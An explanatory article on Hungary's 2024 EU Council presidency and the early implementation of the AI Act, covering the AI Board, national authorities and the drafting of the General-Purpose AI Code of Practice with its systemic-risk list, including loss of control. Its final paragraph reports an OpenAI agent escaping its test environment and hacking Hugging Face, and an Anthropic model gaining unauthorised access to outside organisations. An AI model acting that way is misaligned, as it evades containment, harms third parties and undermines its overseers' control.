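# The Hungarian EU Council presidency and the first months of the AI Act, July to December 2024

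## The AI Act becomes law as Hungary takes the presidency (July and August 2024)

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, one month into Hungary's presidency of the Council of the EU, which ran from 1 July to 31 December. In the Council, ministers of the 27 member states negotiate laws and adopt them together with the European Parliament. The text of the Act was already final, and the remaining work was to set up supervisory bodies, write guidance, and prepare companies and national administrations for duties that would begin in stages from February 2025. Most of this work fell to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to the member states.

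### What a Council presidency can and cannot do

Each member state holds the presidency for six months, so a country's turn comes every thirteen and a half years. The Council of the EU describes the job as mostly chairing. Ministers and officials from the presidency country plan and lead the Council's meetings, except those of the foreign ministers. They also lead most of the preparatory groups in which diplomats and civil servants go through draft laws. They set the agendas, suggest compromise wording when governments disagree, and negotiate with the Parliament on the Council's behalf. They must stay neutral between governments, including their own.

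Political scientists have long asked how much influence the presidency gives a government. Häge (2019) notes in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that the presidency formally only chairs meetings, but that member states have over time added procedural powers over agendas and deal-making, which a government could use for its own ends. The Dublin think tank IIEA similarly writes in *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU* that a presidency cannot determine the EU's political agenda alone, though it can influence the pace. Both kinds of influence work best on a draft law that is still under negotiation, because once a law is finished the chair has no compromise text to write.

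A presidency also cannot propose laws. With few exceptions, only the Commission can do that, and it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The presidency cannot give the Commission instructions either, because the Commission is a separate institution with its own president, who in 2024 was Ursula von der Leyen. The presidency also does not speak for the European Council, the body of heads of state or government, which has had its own permanent president since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009.

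The two Councils are easy to mix up. In July 2024, both Semafor, in *EU officials to boycott Hungarian presidency over Orbán's visits to Moscow, Beijing* (2024), and the German broadcaster DW wrongly wrote that Hungary held the presidency of the European Council. The signature on the AI Act on behalf of the Council, "M. Michel", can cause similar confusion. It is that of Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, not his brother Charles Michel, who was president of the European Council at the time.

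### A law finished before Hungary's turn

Three earlier presidencies had brought the Act through the Council. Czechia held the presidency when ministers agreed their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, and Spain held it when negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The remaining steps took place under Belgium. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June, according to European Sources Online. Mathieu Michel steered the final approval for the Belgian presidency, according to a Belga report carried by European Newsroom.

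Hungary took part in these negotiations as one of 27 governments. In early 2024, its economy ministry said Hungary had consistently argued for rules that would support European businesses without more red tape and leave member states enough flexibility, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary at the Forefront of Embracing the EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The ministry did not identify specific provisions that Hungary had won.

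### What the Act regulates

The Act places duties mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use a system in their professional work. It also covers companies outside the EU if they sell into the EU or if people there use the output of their systems. It exempts military, defence and national security uses, and systems built solely for scientific research. The duties increase with the risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), most AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, carry no obligations.

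At the top of the scale are eight prohibited practices. Article 5, in the full text archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), bans:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- the harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social situation
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone
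- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or political opinions
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

Despite the ban on live identification, police may use it to look for missing persons and victims of abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of certain serious crimes. They normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority first. A company that breaches any of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

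High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, good-quality data, clear information for users and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices and lifts do. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A provider can avoid high-risk classification under Annex III by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

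The transparency duties in Article 50 are lighter. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a machine, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must say that it is one, with looser rules for art and satire.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. All providers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. Providers of models with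 such risk must also test them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

To identify these models, the legislators used the amount of computation that went into training them. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would reach it in under twelve days.

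A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, which can happen before training ends. The provider may then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. Training compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and these two powers let the Commission correct for that.

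### Who supervises it

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Act's references to the AI Office legally mean the Commission. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission and national governments on applying the law consistently. One of the representatives chairs the Board, and the Act does not reserve the chair for the country that holds the Council presidency.

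Two further bodies give advice from outside government. The scientific panel consists of independent experts, chosen by the Commission, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks in particular models. The advisory forum brings together industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. National authorities do most of the day-to-day enforcement of the rules on AI systems. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

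None of these bodies reports to the Council presidency. A presidency that wanted to shape implementation therefore had to use persuasion or its country's seat on the Board.

### Publication and the original timetable

The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Under Article 113, it entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 August. No institution had to take a further decision, and the presidency had no part in setting the date.

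Entry into force did not yet oblige companies to do anything. The same article spread the start of the actual duties over three years:

| Date | What began to apply under the original text | Presidency on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty to ensure staff understand AI ("AI literacy"), prohibited practices | Poland |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models, governance bodies, most penalties, rules for certification bodies | Denmark |
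| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Annex III high-risk systems and transparency duties | Ireland |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in regulated products | Greece |

The staggered dates left some gaps. The bans applied from February 2025 but the chapter on penalties only from August, so for six months a company could violate them without facing the Act's fines. The gap was a year for general-purpose models, because the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

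All four dates fell after Hungary's term. The last two no longer apply to the high-risk rules, which the EU moved in 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows.

### What Hungary promised on AI

The programme of the Hungarian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) had seven priorities: competitiveness, defence, enlargement, illegal migration, cohesion policy (the EU's funding for poorer regions), farming and demographic change. AI was not one of them, but in the chapter on transport, telecommunications and energy, the Hungarian government promised to give particular attention to AI among emerging technologies and to prepare for the implementation of the AI Act "at both the EU and national levels". It planned to do this by "initiating consultations and exchanges of experience through thematic events".

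The government set much firmer goals elsewhere in the programme. It aimed to get ministers to agree a common position on revising the Late Payment Directive, a law about overdue bills between businesses, and to open negotiations with the Parliament. It also planned to have the Council adopt formal conclusions on telecommunications. The digital chapter has no comparable target for AI and no plan for new AI legislation. This was realistic about what a presidency could add, since the Act had been adopted only a few weeks earlier and none of its duties applied yet.

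It was also less than the economy ministry had suggested in early 2024. Gergely Fábián, the state secretary for industrial policy and technology, had called preparation for the Act one of the main topics of the coming presidency. He had also announced a series of events with the Hungarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry to inform businesses about the practical uses of AI. Those events were for Hungarian companies, and were part of Hungary's own preparation for the Act more than its role as chair of the Council.

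### The partial boycott

The presidency ran into political trouble within days, over a matter unrelated to technology. In the first half of July, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, travelled to Ukraine, Russia, Azerbaijan, China and the United States on what he called a "peace mission" to end Russia's war in Ukraine, according to an AP report in Medicine Hat News (2024). His visit to Moscow on 5 July caused a dispute because other EU governments worried that he seemed to be acting for the whole bloc and was undermining its common support for Ukraine.

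The Commission responded on 15 July, three days after the AI Act was published. Its chief spokesman, Eric Mamer, announced that only senior civil servants would represent it at informal Council meetings during the Hungarian presidency. The commissioners also cancelled their customary joint visit to the country holding the presidency. János Bóka, Hungary's minister for European affairs, replied that the Commission "cannot cherry pick institutions and member states it wants to cooperate with" (Cyprus Mail, *Hungary accuses EU Commission of cherry picking for downgrading meeting attendance*, 2024).

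Sweden, Finland and the Baltic countries said they would follow the Commission and send civil servants instead of ministers, but the energy ministers of Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria still came to an informal meeting in Budapest that same week, ABC News reported in *Some EU officials boycott meetings in Hungary over Orbán's visits* (2024). Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, moved a meeting of foreign and defence ministers from Budapest to Brussels, ANSA reported in *EU reacts on Orbán's 'peace mission' and moves key meeting* (2024).

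The Commission boycotted informal meetings, which the presidency hosts, usually in its own country, and where ministers exchange views but pass no laws. Commissioners still attended the formal Councils in Brussels and Luxembourg, where ministers decide on legislation (Eunews, 2024). The meetings that ABC News and ANSA named concerned energy, foreign affairs and defence. The boycott also did not affect the Commission's own work on the AI Act, because the AI Office did not depend on invitations from Budapest. If the boycott affected AI policy at all, it was most likely through the presidency's consultations and thematic events, where attendance was voluntary. Attendance lists would be needed to establish whether senior Commission staff or ministers stayed away from those.

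## The AI Board and the first steps of implementation (September to December 2024)

The AI Board was the only body created by the AI Act that gave Hungary a formal role in late 2024. Its advice does not bind the Commission or national governments. The Board held two official meetings during the Hungarian presidency, on 10 September and 10 December. During the same period, the Commission collected voluntary pledges from companies and began writing guidelines, while national governments worked out who would enforce the law in their own countries.

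### The meetings of June and September

The Commission brought the governments' representatives together for a preparatory session on 19 June 2024, before the Act entered into force and while Belgium still held the presidency. All member states sent delegates, and the Commission sent Roberto Viola, the head of its digital department, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *EU Commission Host First High-Level Meeting of the New EU AI Board* (2024). The notice *Commission Hosts High-Level Meeting to Propel EU's AI Act Implementation* shows that the agenda included how to select a chair, how to take decisions and which sub-groups to create.

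The Commission hosted the Board's first official meeting in Brussels on 10 September. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) describes an agenda with four parts: the Board's own organisation, EU policy on AI, the Commission's first tasks under the Act, and national plans for supervision. The main result was that the Board adopted its rules of procedure. According to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Board meeting sheds light on scientific panel, ban guidelines* (2024), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, the Commission also reported on the scientific panel and on its planned guidelines for the prohibited practices, and three governments outlined how they would organise supervision.

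The AI Office was still hiring. It had recruited 25 technical experts and planned to employ 140 people in all, including lawyers and policy specialists, according to a document that Euronews saw (Kroet, in *Commission brings medical, toys rules in line with AI Act*).

The boycott of Hungary's informal meetings had no visible effect on the Board. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for 10 September shows all 27 member states, including Sweden, Finland and the Baltic countries. Board meetings are attended by officials, and the boycotting governments had stopped sending only ministers. In December, Finland gave a presentation at a meeting chaired by a Hungarian.

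### How the Board takes decisions

Each member state has one vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attends as an observer, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Observers may join the discussion but cannot vote.

The European AI Board's *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) set out how an opinion or recommendation passes:

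1. The AI Office sends the draft to the members at least seven days before the meeting, or three days in urgent cases if the chair agrees.
2. At the meeting, members can comment on the draft before any vote.
3. The chair looks for consensus. If nobody objects, the chair can declare the text adopted without a vote.
4. If any member asks for a formal vote, the text needs a simple majority of the Board's members, which means 14 of the 27.

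The Board can also decide in writing between meetings. Members have at least five working days to vote, and silence counts as agreement. A government that does not reply therefore helps the text pass, whereas abstaining in a formal vote at a meeting makes it harder to reach 14 votes. A majority of members can stop the written procedure and have the question discussed at a meeting.

In practice, the Board has relied on consensus. At its third meeting, on 24 March 2025, every item it adopted passed by consensus, from the agenda to the creation of a new sub-group, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

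### How much influence the Commission kept

A week before the September meeting, *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board's procedures, structure* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported, based on internal documents, that national representatives had heavily amended the draft rules to try to reduce the Commission's influence. The adopted rules partly support this account, but the Act had already settled much of the relationship between the Board and the Commission (European Commission, *Article 65*). The Board could add to those provisions but not remove them.

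| Matter | Already in Article 65 of the Act | Added by the rules of procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | The AI Office attends without a vote | One vote per state; consensus first, then a simple majority of members |
| Calling meetings | The AI Office convenes them when the chair asks | A simple majority of members can also require a meeting |
| Agenda | The AI Office prepares it | The AI Office consults the chair; three states together can propose an item; the Board can change the agenda at the meeting |
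| Sub-groups | Two permanent groups for national authorities; others if the Board wants them | The AI Office chairs them and proposes their tasks; the Board approves the tasks; members may elect a co-chair |

Governments therefore did not secure the AI Office's lack of a vote in September. The rules that let a majority call a meeting and three states put an item on the agenda do limit the Commission. They are consistent with Bertuzzi's account, but it is impossible to tell which of them governments added without seeing the earlier draft.

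The Commission also kept a strong position. Its AI Office chairs every sub-group, and these groups review standards and guidelines in more detail than the full Board can in a day. The rules gave governments ways to correct the Commission's plans but left most of the preparation to the Commission.

### Hungary's three weeks in the chair

Under the Board's rules, the chair was to rotate every six months until the end of 2025, from Hungary to Poland to Denmark, in line with the Council presidency. But the first term was to begin "in the first meeting following that of the adoption" of the rules and end on 31 December 2024. The Board adopted the rules on 10 September and next met on 10 December, so Hungary's term lasted three weeks and included only one full Board meeting.

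The Hungarian government announced the role much earlier. In mid-September its National Economy Ministry said that Hungary had taken over as chair until the end of the year, according to a report by the news agency MTI in XpatLoop's *Hungary Chairs European AI Board* (2024). The ministry named Szabolcs Szolnoki, its state secretary for technology, as Hungary's representative. It said it wanted the Act implemented in a way that helped small and medium-sized companies compete. Hungary did go on to chair the Board in 2024, but under the rules its term had not yet begun when the ministry made the announcement.

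It is less clear who led the meeting on 10 September. Neither the Commission's announcement nor the attendance list names a chair. A Commission official probably chaired it, since the Commission was the host and the members adopted the rules creating the rotation only that day. The members may also have let the Hungarian representative lead part of the meeting informally.

The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024) confirms that the Hungarian representative chaired the December meeting. The AI Office presumably consulted Hungary on the agenda, which would have given it some influence before its term formally started. However, the chair's powers are modest. The chair is consulted on meetings and agendas, establishes consensus or calls a vote, and is responsible for the minutes that the AI Office drafts.

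### The December meeting and the sub-groups

The December meeting lasted a full day. Austria and Norway presented their work on AI literacy. Malta, Finland and Slovenia described their plans for national supervision. Viola presented the Commission's ideas on AI for its new five-year term, and the independent experts leading work on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI reported on their progress. The members also discussed the coming guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system.

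The main formal decision was to approve the tasks of the first sub-groups. The European AI Office's *AI Office, AI Act and AI Board* (2024), a set of slides from October, lists six groups:

- the innovation ecosystem
- prohibited practices
- technical standards
- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision
- general-purpose AI
- the overlap between the AI Act and EU law on medical devices

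A second set of sub-groups followed in early 2025. All of them were already at work by the March meeting, and the Board approved their tasks under a Polish chair. The AI Office planned to start the sub-group for national supervisory authorities in the second half of 2025, since governments had until 2 August to name those authorities.

Some of the groups have since produced practical guidance. The medical devices group and the EU's existing coordination group for that sector wrote answers to common questions about how the two sets of rules fit together. The standards group published an overview of the technical standards companies will be able to use to show that high-risk systems comply, according to the European Commission.

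### Voluntary pledges and the first guidelines

The AI Pact was the Commission's attempt to get companies to act before the law required it. On 25 September 2024, the Commission announced that more than 100 companies had signed its first pledges. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them, while Apple and Meta were not. Signatories promised to adopt a strategy for governing their use of AI, to identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among their staff. The pledges had no legal force. The Commission ran the Pact, and the presidency had no formal part in it.

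The guidelines mattered more for the law itself, because the bans would soon apply and their wording left many cases unclear. The Commission held a public consultation on the prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system from 13 November to 11 December 2024. The Board's discussion on 10 December came one day before the consultation closed.

The Commission published the guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and those on the definition of an AI system on 6 February. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act. The guidelines explain the rules largely through examples. For instance, the ban on emotion recognition prevents a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but not its customers'. The definition depends mainly on whether a system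 infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, so software that only carries out rules written entirely by people falls outside the Act.

At the March 2025 meeting, several Board members asked the Commission to consult member states more and allow longer consultation periods. Members also wanted simple explanatory material alongside the technical guidelines.

### National authorities and Hungary's own law

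The Act's first deadline for governments, 2 November 2024, fell during Hungary's presidency. By then, each member state had to publish a list of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under Article 77, these bodies can demand the documentation that providers and deployers must keep on high-risk systems. If the documentation does not show whether a system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the system.

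Naming the supervisory authorities took longer. Only Spain's delegation to the September 2024 meeting included a dedicated AI supervision agency. Most of the others came from ministries or general digital agencies. In March 2025, less than five months before the August deadline, the Commission was still surveying governments about their "tentative planning". Board members reported a shortage of resources and difficulty finding technical experts.

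This step was slow because, although the AI Act applies directly in every member state, each country still has to decide which authorities will enforce it, what powers they will have and how they will impose penalties. In Hungary, a 2024 government resolution set 30 November 2024 as the deadline for a draft law on these matters, so the draft was due before Hungary chaired the Board in December. Parliament adopted the law, Act LXXV of 2025, only in October 2025, almost eleven months after the deadline for the draft and more than two months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

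The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council, which helps to implement the AI Act and shape the national AI strategy, first met on 15 December 2025 under Government Commissioner László Palkovics, according to *The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council adopts a closing declaration* by NMHH, the country's media and communications authority. This was almost a year after the presidency ended, so the national preparation promised in the presidency programme had lagged.

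Ireland was slower than Hungary. Its law setting up a central coordinating authority, the AI Office of Ireland, was not signed until 21 July 2026, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise (2026). Ireland had taken over the Council presidency, and with it the chair of the AI Board, three weeks earlier.

### The end of the rotating chair

The rotation that gave Hungary the chair was meant to be temporary. Under the 2024 rules, the Board had until 1 January 2026 to decide how to select its chair and how long the chair would serve. In March 2025, it created a sub-group to review the rules. Austria pushed for an overhaul that could limit the Commission's influence and strengthen an elected chair, according to MLex's *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge*.

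In September 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI regulators' body set to change leadership structure to elected head* that an elected chair would take over the AI Board in early 2026. Two months later, the plan had stalled because governments could not agree on how to change the rules, and the rotating chair was expected to stay until June 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, chaired the Board's March meeting, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). The rotation continued past June. The September meeting took place under the Irish presidency, with Moldova attending as an observer for the first time, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

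The Board finally endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, at a meeting that Ireland chaired. Members will now elect the chair for a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Commission expects the first meeting under these rules in early March 2027. Unlike Hungary in 2024, Lithuania will therefore not automatically chair the Board when it takes over the Council presidency in January.

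## Drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July to December 2024)

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office organised the work. The first two drafts appeared during the Hungarian presidency, on 14 November and 19 December 2024. The presidency had no part in writing them, and Hungary's influence was limited to its seat on the AI Board and its three weeks as the Board's chair.

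### Why the Act needed a code

The Act describes the duties of model providers briefly. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, one of which is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The article does not specify which risks to look for, how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable.

EU law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. No such standards existed for general-purpose models, and the duties were due to begin on 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice (*Article 56*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The deadline was 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was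 ready by August, the Commission could impose common rules itself (*Article 56*, euaiact.com). Companies therefore had a reason to take part, because they might have less influence over binding rules written by the Commission.

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) states in its preamble that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. The benefit of signing is mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. Providers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission expects them to explain how, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. These providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw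 at any time.

### Who wrote it, and how fast

Over the summer of 2024, the AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part and held a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Almost 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September. They came from industry, universities, civil society and national governments, and the drafting took place in four working groups:

- transparency and copyright, led by the computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert
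- identifying and assessing systemic risk, led by the AI researcher Matthias Samwald
- technical measures against systemic risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio
- governance of systemic risk, led by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament

Eight vice-chairs worked with the five chairs. According to the chairs' statement in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chose all thirteen for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the outcome. It also gave them legal advice and organisational support. The Commission chose the drafters through the AI Office and would later assess their work with the AI Board, but it did not write the Code itself.

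The timetable was tight. The AI Office held a workshop for model providers on 23 October, and the experts published their first draft on 14 November. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November and the plenary met on 22 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Written comments were due on 28 November. Participants sent 354, and the experts had three weeks to read them and produce a second draft.

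The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists the separate meetings through which governments and the Parliament followed the work. The experts presented the first draft to the Board's group on general-purpose AI on 27 November, reported to the full Board on 10 December, and met members of the European Parliament on 11 December.

### The 22 measures of the first draft

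The first draft has 36 pages and 22 measures. The first five measures apply to providers of general-purpose models, and the rest concern models with systemic risk.

| Measures | Subject | What a signatory would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Documentation | Record how the model works and how it was trained and tested, for the AI Office and for companies building on it |
| 3–5 | Copyright | Adopt a copyright policy, respect opt-outs from data mining and publish how it does so |
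| 6 | Risk taxonomy | Base its risk assessment on a common list of systemic risks |
| 7 | Safety and Security Framework | Set out its policies for assessing and reducing those risks |
| 8–11 | Risk assessment | Identify and analyse risks, collect evidence, and repeat this throughout the model's life |
| 12–14 | Mitigation and decisions | Match safeguards to risks, report the results and decide whether to proceed |
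| 15–22 | Governance | Assign responsibility, allow outside assessment, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and inform the AI Office and the public |

The documentation measures separate what the AI Office may see from what business customers receive. For example, both would learn the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), but only the AI Office would learn how much computation and energy the model used.

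The copyright measures build on a 2019 EU directive that permits text and data mining of works to which the user has lawful access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Signatories would use only web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid. They would also make "best efforts" to respect other machine-readable opt-outs and take reasonable steps to avoid piracy sites.

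Measure 6 lists six types of systemic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the automation of AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. It also lists possible sources of risk, including capabilities such as self-replication, tendencies such as deceiving users, and features of a model's surroundings, such as the tools it can access and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

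The experts planned three levels of detail. A measure is a general commitment, a sub-measure is a specific action under it, and a key performance indicator (KPI) is a way to check whether the company has done it. Measure 11, for example, commits signatories to assessing risk throughout a model's life. Under Sub-Measure 11.3, they would repeat the relevant tests at least every six months while the model is in use. A KPI might set out what counts as an adequate test. The experts had not had time to write this third level, and instead filled the draft with boxes of open questions, such as what should count as a serious incident.

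### From a dangerous capability to a decision

Oliver and colleagues proposed "if-then" requirements to make safeguards depend on what a model can do. If tests show that a model has a certain capability, then the provider must have certain safeguards in place, with KPIs to guide them. The draft spreads the steps over several measures, which a hypothetical company training a large new model would go through as follows:

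1. Before training, the company estimates how much computation it will use and notifies the AI Office if the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Its framework already defines warning signs for cyberattacks and sorts them into tiers of severity. At least one tier must mark a risk that is intolerable without safeguards.
2. During training, it tests the model at regular milestones. The draft suggests every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a hundredfold increase would include three such tests. The testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, for instance with extra training or better prompts.
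3. At the third test, the model finds and exploits unknown software flaws without human help, which places it in the intolerable tier.
4. The company applies the safeguards that its framework lists for this tier. It might train the model to refuse such requests, monitor users and tighten protection of the model's weights, the files that a thief would need in order to run it.
5. It tests the model again with the safeguards in place and writes a Safety and Security Report. Independent experts also test the model before release.
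6. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, the company stops. Otherwise it may release the model, after sending the report to the AI Office.

This procedure forces a company to decide in advance, while it has less commercial pressure to explain away a bad result, what would make it stop. But the draft left the most important choices to the company. Each company would define its own tiers, and the experts were still asking what those tiers should be. Sub-Measure 14.2 also allowed a company to proceed after a stop if it improved its safeguards or presented a cost-benefit analysis. The framework had to specify when outside bodies such as the AI Office would have input or need to give permission, but the draft did not itself specify any such cases. Without KPIs, a regulator would have struggled to prove that a weak framework violated the Code.

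### Objections and replies

Industry's main complaint was that the Code went further than the law, and this complaint continued after the drafting ended. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the final text contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes the final Code as helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

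Both sides have a point. The first draft included outside testing and the publication of companies' risk reports, whereas Article 55 requires testing but does not mention outside testers or require companies to publish those reports. On the other hand, a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks means little until someone specifies what a good assessment involves, and a company that dislikes the Code's answer can offer its own. However, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code, so it can become the benchmark even for companies that reject it.

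Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, objected to the choice of systemic risks. Signatories had to treat the six listed types as systemic risks but could decide whether to add others. Loss of control was one of the six, while major accidents and large-scale privacy violations were only suggested additions. The experts said the taxonomy was open to change and asked participants what criteria to use for including risks. This was reasonable for a first draft, but it meant the experts had published a list before settling the criteria for it.

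Rightsholders considered the copyright measures too weak. The measures often required only "reasonable" steps or "best efforts". A website's owner controls its robots.txt file, so an author or musician whose work appears on someone else's site cannot use it to opt out. The draft required companies to give the AI Office information about their data sources on request, but rightsholders would not see it. The Act instead provides them with a public summary of training data, and the AI Office was preparing the template for it separately from the Code.

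Civil society groups criticised unequal access to the process. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the working groups open to everyone, and two weeks was little time for a small organisation to comment on 36 pages. The Commission replied that it would share minutes of the workshops with all participants, which would let them see what companies had argued, but only afterwards.

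### What changed in the second draft

The second draft replaced the 22 measures with 21 commitments. Each commitment contained measures, and some also had sample KPIs. The number fell because the experts merged the two documentation measures into one commitment and the three copyright measures into another. They also split safety and security safeguards into separate commitments and added one on evaluating risk.

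Several changes responded to worries about the burden on companies. Under a new principle, the Code should recognise cheaper methods if a provider can show that they are at least as safe. The experts also wrote that a company modifying someone else's model should be responsible only for its modification, and that providers who release their weights freely may need different rules because they have fewer ways to control a model after release. In the principles, the experts replaced degrees of severity with "risk tiers", having asked in the first draft whether "severity" was a confusing term.

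The larger disputes remained open. The chairs warned that they had concentrated on clarifications and might not yet have reached some of the unchanged passages. They asked for comments by 15 January 2025 and planned a third draft for February, after Poland had taken over the presidency.

### The final Code and its signatories

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late, according to Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission*. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission confirmed the Code as an official way to demonstrate compliance on 1 August, one day before the duties began.

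Much of the November structure remained, though the KPIs were dropped. Companies still write a Safety and Security Framework, define risk tiers in advance, test models throughout their life and send a report to the AI Office. The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six to four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It no longer includes discrimination and automated AI research as separate risks. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

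Outside testing remained in the Code, with exceptions, for instance when a company cannot find a qualified tester. In November 2024, the experts had asked who would count as qualified. The AI Office later held a workshop on the question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The first list had 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, according to Kroet (2025). Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained of "overreach" in the rest. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list.

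The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September. Eight names had disappeared and one had been added. The large developers all stayed, so the Code still covers nearly the same leading models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine model providers on 2 August 2026. Its first major test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

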